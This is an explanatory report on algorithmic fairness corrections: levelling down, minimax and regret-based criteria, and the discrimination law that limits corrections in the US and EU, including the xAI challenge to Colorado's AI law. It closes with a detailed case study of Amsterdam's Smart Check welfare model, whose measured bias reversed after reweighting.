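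Levelling down can also happen through prices. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads so that their audiences would be more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced disparities on the settlement's own measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities such as housing. The settlement did not require Meta to maintain the total number of ads shown. In simulations, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that adding such a requirement prevented levelling down.

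### Rules that give no credit for levelling down

Instead of measuring the gap, a developer can look at how badly the model serves each group. Write R(g) for a group's *risk*, its average loss under the model, which in the screening example is the share of its cancers that the test misses. The main alternatives to equal risks are:

- **Minimax fairness:** choose the model that makes the largest R(g) as small as possible.
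- **Pareto efficiency:** reject a model if another available model has an equal or lower R(g) for every group and a strictly lower one for at least one group.
- **No harm:** require that R(g) is no higher than under the existing model, for every group.

The table adds two invented options to the screening example. It gives the cancers missed per 1,000 in each group.

| Option | Missed in A | Missed in B | Gap | Larger figure |
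|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 100 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Withhold some of A's results | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Retrain with more weight on B | 180 | 220 | 40 | 220 |
| Lower the cut-off for B only | 100 | 240 | 140 | 240 |

Someone who looks only at the gap between A and B will withhold A's results. Under minimax fairness the hospital would retrain the test, and under the no-harm rule it would lower B's cut-off.

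Minimax fairness neither rewards nor penalises withholding results, so the first two rows would tie at 300 if they were the only options. Pareto efficiency breaks the tie in favour of the original test, which is why *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) combines the two criteria. Pareto efficiency alone gives little guidance on distribution. Here it rules out the first two rows, since lowering B's cut-off is at least as good for both groups, but it does not rank the other two. If false alarms also count as a loss, it no longer rules out the original test, because the lower cut-off sends more healthy people in B for needless follow-up.

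Minimax fairness can also accept a large loss to a better-off group for a smaller gain to the worst-off group. Compared with lowering B's cut-off, retraining finds 20 more cancers in B but misses 80 more in A. Parfit's Priority View would let a large enough loss to the better-off outweigh a small gain to the worse-off, but minimax fairness does not. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) therefore provides relaxed versions that trade the worst group's risk against overall accuracy. It also reports cases in which minimax fairness did much better than equalising outcomes.

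However, equal risks are not always wasteful. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) proves that if the groups' risks are equal and no other model would lower all of them, the model satisfies minimax fairness, meaning that the largest group risk is as low as possible. This is because, when all risks are equal, a model with a smaller largest risk would have to lower every group's risk.

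*OxonFair* (2024) points to cases where ordinary training of a very flexible model already gives a minimax solution, so the special method changes nothing. A large image model that makes no errors on its training data has zero risk for every group in that data, even if it does much worse for B on new patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer a minimum standard for every group, such as finding at least 75% of cancers. Lowering A's rate does not help meet that standard. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and raising a group's rate to it usually produces more false positives. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* recommends adjusting results for an underdiagnosed group where follow-up is low-risk and the potential gain is high, preferably with a person checking referrals. In bowel cancer screening, for example, a specialist nurse can assess whether a patient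 is fit for a colonoscopy.

### When one group is harder to predict

If tumours in B really are harder to see, and no available method can miss fewer than 280 per 1,000, minimax fairness would allow misses in A to rise almost to 280 for a tiny improvement in B. One response is to measure each group's *regret*, the difference between its risk under the chosen model and the lowest risk that any model could achieve for it. A developer can then minimise the largest regret instead of the largest risk.

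Minimising the largest regret can also make predictions much worse for one group. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their age. Compared with guessing the average income for everybody, using age could improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the largest regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement. White workers got −74%, meaning the model predicted their incomes less accurately than the average did.

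Han and colleagues propose comparing the share of the possible improvement that each group receives:

share for group g = (baseline risk − model's risk) ÷ (baseline risk − lowest achievable risk)

Maximizing the smallest share gave both groups 57%. The method guarantees that no group does worse than the baseline. But the baseline was a crude guess, so white workers could still do worse than they would under a model trained without correction. A developer who wants to rule that out would have to use the existing model as the baseline.

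Some gaps may not call for a correction. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* argues that differences with clinical or biological causes are not unfair, but do require caution in using the model. Doctors using the screening test might, for example, treat a negative result in B as weaker evidence. But not every persistent gap has such a cause, and B's results might instead be poor because the training data contained few patients like them. Even good data cannot guarantee equal performance. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that with a finite amount of data, no learning procedure can always avoid unequal results, even where a perfectly accurate and fair rule exists.

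### Separate models and cut-offs

Much of the conflict arises because both groups share one model. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) studies training a separate model for each group instead. If each model minimises its own group's R(g), improving B's model does not make A worse off. Using a separate cut-off for each group is simpler, since the hospital can keep its single model.

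Training a separate model for each group leaves each model with fewer examples, which matters most for small groups. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) found that separate models did well when the groups were balanced in the data. On Ham10000, a collection of skin images, separate models for each sex or age group did no better than a shared model. Separate cut-offs for each group avoid this problem but cannot make an uninformative score more informative.

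It may also be unclear which model to use for a given person. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* warns that racial and ethnic categories are neither clear-cut nor mutually exclusive, and that separate models can encourage the false belief that differences in outcomes are biological.

Both approaches use group membership to decide individual cases, which the law sometimes forbids. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes a method that learns how to divide people between models without this information. These groups may not match the protected ones, so the hospital would still need to know who belongs to B to check whether B's patients are better off.

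## What the law allows a correction to do

US law prohibits two kinds of employment discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. If a hiring test screens out mostly Black applicants, an employer who keeps using it risks a disparate impact claim. But if the employer changes the results because of the applicants' race, applicants harmed by the change can claim disparate treatment.

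The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out Black workers at a higher rate, and the company had not shown that they predicted job performance. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. A worker first has to show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can still win by showing that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business, unless the worker shows that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served it as well with less disparity.

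Since 1991, Title VII has also forbidden one of the most common corrections, which is to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this rule after some state employment agencies had ranked applicants only against others of their own race. An employer who sets a lower cut-off for women on a hiring model's score is probably breaking the rule, even if the model underrates women.

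### Three Supreme Court cases

In 2003, firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took written and oral exams for promotion. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). Because the city had to promote from the top of the list, no Black candidate could have become a lieutenant or captain immediately. The city threw out the results, saying it feared a disparate impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) they won by five votes to four.

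Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that discarding the results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates was not enough, because the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally good alternative with less disparity. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the city had good reason to doubt exams that gave the written part 60% of the weight, when other fire departments relied more on simulations of the job.

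Kennedy added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Timing therefore matters for software. An employer who runs a model, sees who came top and reruns it to get different winners is in much the same position as New Haven. Comparing several models before anyone applies is closer to the design work that Kennedy allowed.

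In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held unlawful two admissions programmes that considered race directly. Harvard and the University of North Carolina could both count an applicant's race as a plus. Under the Constitution, a government body that classifies people by race has to show a compelling reason and a close fit between the classification and that reason. Chief Justice John Roberts found the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, too vague for a court to measure. He also found that the programmes had no clear end point and used race against some applicants. A lower court had found that considering race cut the number of Asian Americans Harvard admitted by 11.1%. Roberts rejected Harvard's claim that race was only ever a plus, because admissions are "zero-sum" and favouring some applicants disadvantages others.

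That resembles Bengtson's point about competitive goods, but the constitutional test also applies to goods that aren't competitive. A public parole board with a separate cut-off for Black prisoners would have to pass that test even if no white prisoner's chances fell.

The ruling covers public bodies and colleges that take federal money, and it plainly bars them from using an admissions model that adds points for race. It does not settle whether they may choose a race-neutral rule partly for its effect on racial balance, as Texas did when it guaranteed university admission to the top tenth of each high school class. Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the top pupils of each middle school. Asian American applicants' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the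 case in 2024, with two justices dissenting.

In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that majority-group workers do not have to meet an extra requirement to prove discrimination, because Title VII protects individuals without distinguishing between majority and minority groups. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, applied for a management job that went to a lesbian colleague. The department then demoted her and gave her old post to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her claim because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement but did not decide whether the department had discriminated against her. A man who believes he was denied a job because of a corrected hiring model now has to prove the same things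 as a woman would, anywhere in the country.

### Designing a model and deciding a case

None of these cases involved software, and legal scholars disagree about how far they apply to it. Joshua Kroll and colleagues warned in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that, after *Ricci*, an employer who found bias in a model already in use might not be free to fix it. Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that New Haven's mistake was to take an adverse action against identifiable people because of race, and that changing a model for future applicants takes nothing from any particular person.

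Kim went further in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), arguing that many of the ways developers can use data on race do not amount to disparate treatment at all. For example, they can use it to discover that a model underrates Black applicants, or that the training data contain too few of them. Nobody is entitled to the results of a flawed model, so removing the flaw doesn't give preference to those who gain. The same reasoning applies to the college whose examiners marked B too harshly.

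In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent defends a more ambitious correction, in which the developer trains the model to satisfy a fairness constraint. The developer uses race in training, but the finished model need not take an applicant's race as an input. Bent argues that this could be legal under both *Ricci* and the ban on adjusting scores. He bases part of his argument on older cases that allowed voluntary affirmative action. In one of them, decided in 1987, the Supreme Court upheld a California county agency's decision to promote a woman who had scored 73 in an interview over a man who had scored 75. Women then held none of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs.

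| Use of group data | Position in US hiring law |
|---|---|
| Comparing a model's selection rates by group | Lawful, and usually the only way to detect disparate impact |
| Choosing a model that never receives group membership, partly because it has a smaller gap | Lawful according to Kim and Bent, but the Supreme Court has not decided |
| Throwing out a ranking after seeing who came top | Lawful only with a strong basis in evidence |
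| Adjusting scores or setting cut-offs by group | Forbidden for employment tests |

The obvious objection concerns the second row and relies on *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). The Court held there that a neutral rule is intentional discrimination if a legislature chose it "because of" its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A critic can say that a developer who picks a model for its smaller gap does so because fewer members of A will succeed. Kim's argument is a strong reply when the original model was wrong about B, but a weaker one when the model was accurate and the developer simply wanted a different balance.

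Bent's constitutional argument also predates the Harvard decision. Roberts's opinion in that case still allows public bodies to use race to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, but it offers little support for an agency that wants equal rates for their own sake.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Disparate impact law gives employers a reason to look for corrections that do not use group membership to decide who is selected. Suppose an employer has 300 applicants from A and 200 from B and wants to interview 80. Its model selects 60 from A (20%) and 20 from B (10%), partly because it gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment. The developer trains a second model without that information. It selects 51 from A (17%) and 29 from B (14.5%), and the people it selects do equally well in the job. The second model is a *less discriminatory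 alternative*. It moves nine interviews from A to B, although neither model uses applicants' group membership as an input.

Such alternatives may be common. Emily Black, Pauline Kim and colleagues point out in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that developers can usually build many models that predict about equally well overall but make different mistakes. A developer who stops at the first accurate model may therefore be imposing an unnecessary disparity. Black and her colleagues argue that companies covered by civil rights law should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models before they use one, because rejected applicants can rarely do that search themselves. Applicants usually have neither the training data nor the model.

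A developer who tries hundreds of models will also find some whose gap is small only by chance, and that gap may be larger among new applicants. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas find that purely numerical definitions of such an algorithm have problems without fresh data to test the models on, and conclude that the law has to rely partly on a standard of reasonableness.

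It is also unclear how much accuracy an employer or lender has to give up. The law firm Relman Colfax, which monitored the online lender Upstart under an agreement with civil rights groups, ended its work in 2024 at an impasse with the company over this question. If the second model in the example selected slightly worse workers, the employer could argue that the model did not serve the business equally well, and no statute sets a numerical limit on how much worse an alternative model can be.

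### xAI and the United States against Colorado

The federal government has turned against disparate impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise enforcing it, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organisations it funds. An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so workers can still bring disparate impact claims. In another order that month, Trump criticised Colorado's law on "algorithmic discrimination", saying it might force AI models to produce false results. The order also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains.

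The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance and similar matters. Developers and the companies using their systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the legislature defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected attribute. Companies would also have had to assess their systems every year. Two exemptions mattered for the dispute. One allowed companies to use a system solely to test for and prevent discrimination. The other allowed use solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

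xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. Most of xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) concerns other parts of the Constitution. The company argues that the law would force Grok to express the state's views on race, regulate business outside Colorado and leave key terms too vague, with penalties of $20,000 per violation. But it also claims that Colorado violated equal protection by forbidding differential treatment in general while promoting the kind it favours.

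The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April and concentrated on equal protection. This was its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argues that Colorado's law compels discrimination by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, and permits it by exempting efforts to increase diversity.

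The claim about compulsion depends on how companies would behave. The department says in the federal complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, that companies would have to act on disparities before any court had found them unlawful. It argues that because disparities are inevitable, companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems until the gaps disappeared, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". This worry is realistic because a company can check in an afternoon whether selection rates are equal, while proving that an unequal rate is justified may take expert witnesses.

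Colorado has not yet had to defend its law in court, but the text supports several defences. The law covered only unlawful disparities, so a company with a justified model had no duty to equalise anything. A company had to take reasonable care, and the state had to presume it had done so if it met the law's documentation and risk-management requirements. The law also did not prescribe a method, so a company could have replaced a misleading input or searched for a less discriminatory alternative without deciding anyone's case by race.

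The department's argument would also be hard to limit to Colorado, because Title VII puts similar pressure on every large employer. If the department is right about compulsion, much of the federal disparate impact law that Congress passed in 1991 is in doubt too. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in his *Ricci* concurrence that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate impact law is compatible with equal protection.

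Both challengers described the exemption more broadly than the legislature wrote it. xAI's introduction and the department's announcement mention diversity and historical discrimination but omit that the exemption covers only efforts to expand a pool. Advertising a job at more colleges expands the pool, but choosing a less qualified applicant from it does not. Even Cohen, who opposes all racial preferences, approves of advertising more widely. A state exemption also could not excuse anyone from Title VII.

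Still, the challengers have a point, because the definition already covered only unlawful treatment. The exemption would therefore change the result only for conduct that was otherwise unlawful. For example, a company might show a job advertisement only to women and call this expanding the pool. Colorado could answer that legislatures often add exemptions just to remove doubt, but it would have to explain why this one was needed.

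Brett Shumate, the head of the Justice Department's Civil Division, repeated the charge that laws like Colorado's make AI models produce false results. Some corrections do make results less accurate, such as equalising two groups' predicted loan repayment rates when their actual rates differ. But if a model underestimates one group's repayment rate, correcting that error makes its predictions more accurate.

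According to News From The States, Democratic legislators promoted the law as the country's first comprehensive AI law, with safeguards against discrimination in decisions on matters such as loans, jobs and school admissions. A practical argument for the law is that a rejected applicant seldom knows that a model was involved, let alone how it treats other people, so requiring companies to look for discrimination could reveal cases that no individual would find. Several leading Colorado Democrats had doubts as well. Attorney General Phil Weiser, the defendant in the lawsuit, had called the law "really problematic". Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with "reservations", and his stated worry was its effect on innovation and competition, not reverse discrimination.

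The court has not ruled on any of this. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a pause that neither side opposed. Under it, Weiser's office may not investigate or penalise violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI to block enforcement. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The pause also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, and the legislature soon passed one.

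On 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the 2024 law. It contains no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and no diversity exemption. Companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, and explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days. People can then have wrong data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review. State anti-discrimination law still applies, and courts will divide fault between the developer and the company using the system.

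The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* presents the new act as a balance between protecting consumers and not overburdening business. Under the act, a woman whose loan application failed because of a wrong address history can find out and get the error fixed. But the act doesn't entitle her to know whether the model rejects women more often than men, and companies no longer have a specific duty to check.

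Colorado never enforced the 2024 law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The state published revised draft rules for its replacement in October 2026 and held a hearing on them that month. Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least a year to comply on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. According to the docket, the court had not ruled on the merits by mid-November. Both disputed provisions are gone, so the court may never have to decide whether preventing disparate impact is itself discrimination. The argument has continued after the repeal, though, and Sequeira (2026) reported in July, in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, that a federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out Colorado's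 repealed law.

### European rules

European Union law draws a similar line between direct discrimination and *indirect discrimination*, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify such a rule if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Unlike the US Constitution, the EU's treaties expressly allow *positive action*, meaning specific advantages for an under-represented sex or measures to offset disadvantages at work. Separate directives allow such measures for race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

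The EU's Court of Justice has kept these exceptions narrow. In *Kalanke* (1995), the German city of Bremen had to promote a woman over an equally qualified man wherever women held less than half of the posts. The court struck this down because the preference was automatic. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that let a man win if reasons specific to him outweighed the preference. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex. By that standard, the Californian promotion the US Supreme Court upheld in 1987 might have failed if the two-point difference meant the man was better qualified. Hiring software that automatically adds points to every woman's score would probably fail too. Software that identifies ties, and leaves a person to consider each candidate before applying a preference, is more likely to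 be allowed.

Even before they attempt a correction, European developers may not be allowed to know who belongs to which group. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, forbids organisations from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. This ban doesn't cover sex or age, so it is often easier to test a model for sex bias than for racial bias. Similarly, US federal rules generally stop lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending.

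The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. As an exception, they may process sensitive data to detect and correct such bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, not share them with other organisations, and delete them once the bias is corrected. The exception covers only the use of the data, so a developer who uses them to find that a model disfavours one ethnic group still has to choose a remedy that discrimination law allows.

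These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The European Commission had also proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data beyond high-risk systems, so that more developers could check for bias.

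## Amsterdam's welfare model, where the bias changed direction

After Amsterdam corrected its welfare model for bias against applicants without Dutch nationality, the bias changed direction in a live pilot. This is the clearest case of reversal in a real public service, although the correction may not have caused it. The city could compare applicants by nationality, sex and age, so it tested the model for bias in 2022, before using it on anyone.

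### How the model worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker can pass the application to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city designed a model called Smart Check to choose which applications to investigate, in place of the caseworker. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

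Smart Check turned 15 features of an application into a risk score and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The features included the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses on file. They did not include nationality or sex, and the city tried to leave out stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. The city dropped age after the Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and advocates, objected to it. The council still wanted the whole project stopped. The city explained in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would make the decision.

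The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label left room for interpretation.

The city chose the false positive share for its fairness test because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure was more about efficiency than about the burden on vulnerable groups.

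### Bias in the original model and in the caseworkers

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the uncorrected model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (flagged) | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |

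By the city's chosen measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged (17.68 ÷ 13.70 = 1.29). But when the model flagged someone, the flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch.

Two of these rows give the base rates. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group that did not warrant investigation. This is 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40%, for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53%, for Dutch applicants, so the base rates are about 60% and 47%. The model caught 59% of the warranted cases among non-Dutch applicants and 44% among Dutch ones. It flagged Dutch applicants less often than non-Dutch applicants, both when investigation was warranted and when it was not.

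Lighthouse Reports doesn't state which data these base rates come from, but rates this high resemble those in the past investigations, where caseworkers had already picked out the people they found suspicious. They are therefore not a reliable measure of the share of all applicants who make serious errors.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, whereas the model was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants and, by 14%, men.

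The caseworkers' bias may have caused the model's bias in the opposite direction. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to the investigators on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would find nothing, and the records would show a lower base rate for Dutch applicants than for others. A model trained on those records would learn to treat features common among Dutch applicants as signs of low risk, and would flag other people more. The same process would explain why caseworkers who were too quick to investigate women led to a model that was too quick to flag men. Lighthouse Reports raises a different possibility, that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly label non-Dutch people's applications as worth investigating. The published figures are consistent with either explanation.

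### How the city reweighted the data

The city tried to remove the bias by *reweighting*, which means making some training cases count for more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula for the weight of each case:

weight = (group's share of all cases × label's share of all cases) ÷ share of cases with both that group and that label

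The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated. The bottom is how common it really is. Here is an invented set of 1,000 past investigations, 400 of people with a non-Western nationality and 600 of people with a Western one:

| Past cases | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 208 | 0.87 |
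| Non-Western, not worthy | 160 | 192 | 1.20 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 280 | 312 | 1.11 |
| Western, not worthy | 320 | 288 | 0.90 |

Before weighting, 60% of the non-Western cases and 47% of the Western ones are investigation-worthy. After weighting, the figure is 52% in both groups. The engineers then retrain the model, and a mistake on a case with a weight of 1.20 counts 1.2 times as much as a mistake on a case with a weight of 1. Treating features common among non-Western applicants as signs of risk therefore does less to reduce the model's training error. The engineers need to know nationality to set the weights, but the finished model can score applicants without it.

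Amsterdam's weights went in the same four directions as those in the table. The city did not try to correct for sex or any other attribute.

Reweighting usually lowers the share of people flagged in one group and raises it in another. In one simulation by Ionescu and colleagues, with two groups of equal size, it lowered the share from 12.6% to 11.7% in the group with the higher base rate and raised it from 8.5% to 9.5% in the other. Their main concern is medicine, where the harm is that the first group misses out on care. In a welfare investigation, a flag is a burden, so the harm falls on the second group, which in Amsterdam would be the Dutch applicants.

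The city tested the reweighted model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The original model had wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. After reweighting, the false positive shares were almost the same for these two groups, and also for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before. The city told residents in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

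### What got worse after the correction

Even before the pilot, two other gaps had grown. The false discovery rate was already worse for Dutch applicants, and that gap widened. The original model also had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and reweighting increased the difference. The city later said its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

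Lighthouse Reports calls both of these trade-offs unavoidable. But the impossibility theorems allow every gap to shrink, and Amsterdam's own figures leave room for it. Suppose better information had let the model catch seven more warranted cases per 100 Dutch applicants and drop two wrong flags per 100 non-Dutch applicants. The gaps would have changed as follows:

| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Original model | With better information |
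|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 | 9.5 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 13.1 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Reweighting gives a model no new information about anyone, so the growing gap in Amsterdam is unsurprising, but it wasn't inevitable.

The theorems have even less to do with the parents. They concern several measures for the same groups, and they don't imply that correcting for nationality must hurt people with children. Perhaps the retrained model relied more on features common among parents, such as their housing situation. Checking for bias against parents might have led to a different correction that avoided this.

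### The pilot

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, though the city says it began in April. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants. Both gaps had reversed since the first tests and now ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' gaps.

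The model also failed at its main purpose. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations, although the city wanted fewer, and that investigators were barely more likely to find a real problem than under the old process.

The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to a project page on Openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the account from Lighthouse Reports, because if investigations rise and the share that find a problem stays the same, needless investigations must rise too. The project page gives no figures, so the more detailed Lighthouse Reports account deserves more weight on effectiveness, but "inconclusive" may be the better description of the bias results.

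### Did the reweighting cause the reversal?

The timing is a reason for doubt. The reweighted model had already produced roughly even results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the 2021–22 applications. Unless the city altered the model before the pilot, something other than the model changed.

The gap between men and women also reversed. Reweighting had left men worse off than women in the earlier test, but women were worse off in the pilot. The same cause may have reversed both this gap and the one between nationalities.

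The correction could still have contributed to the reversal. If an outside change had pushed the gap four points towards harming Dutch applicants, the original model would have come out even, because it started four points worse for non-Dutch applicants. The corrected model started even, so it would have ended up four points worse for Dutch applicants. In that case, the reversal would have required both the correction and the outside change.

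Reweighting can also overshoot by itself, because it equalises base rates in the training data without accounting for the model's errors. In one simulation by Ionescu and colleagues, a decision tree model missed almost the same share of true cases in both groups before reweighting, which created a gap of 4.3 points against the group with the higher base rate. In most of their simulations, however, the gap shrank without reversing. The researchers also gave their models group membership as an input, which Amsterdam's model did not have, and they warn that the effects may differ without it. The even result on the 2021–22 applications is the best evidence against a simple overshoot in Amsterdam.

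The same model may have given different results because the applicants had changed. The two sets of applications were more than a year apart, and the earlier ones date from the Covid pandemic. If fewer of the Dutch applicants in 2023 had real problems with their paperwork, more of the flags on them would have been wrong. This is plausible, but neither the city nor Lighthouse Reports has shown how the two sets of applicants differed.

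Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low in the pilot. The model had learned from data in which most cases were worth investigating, so its scores were probably too high for ordinary applicants, which would explain why it flagged too many of them. The choice of cut-off can also determine which group is wrongly flagged more often. Suppose that 25% of blameless Dutch applicants and 20% of blameless non-Dutch applicants score above 0.56, but only 5% and 8% score above 0.75. A cut-off of 0.56 would wrongly flag Dutch applicants more often, while a cut-off of 0.75 would wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants more often. But if the city used 0.56 in both tests, the cut-off alone cannot explain why the results changed between them.

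The labels are another weak point, because people decide whether a flag was wrong. In the earlier test, experts judged old applications, and their answers had no consequences. In the pilot, enforcement staff handled live cases that they knew the model had flagged. If they applied a stricter standard to some groups than the experts had, the measured bias could have changed direction without any change in whom the model flagged.

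The 22% difference between women and men could also be due to chance. Lighthouse Reports does not give the number of people behind it. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women instead, the chance would be only about one in thirty. The same 22% could therefore be weak or fairly good evidence of bias, depending on how often the model wrongly flagged people.

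The measured bias did reverse, but the cause is unknown. Running both versions of the model on the pilot applications would directly test whether the reweighting was responsible. If the original version was also biased against Dutch nationals, the reweighting could not be the whole cause. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for both versions and for three sets of data, but its account does not include this comparison. The comparison would be imperfect, because investigators may never have examined some of the people whom only the original version would have flagged.

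### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the project. He later said he could not have justified a pilot whose algorithm turned out to be heavily biased. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. The council agreed to stop the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

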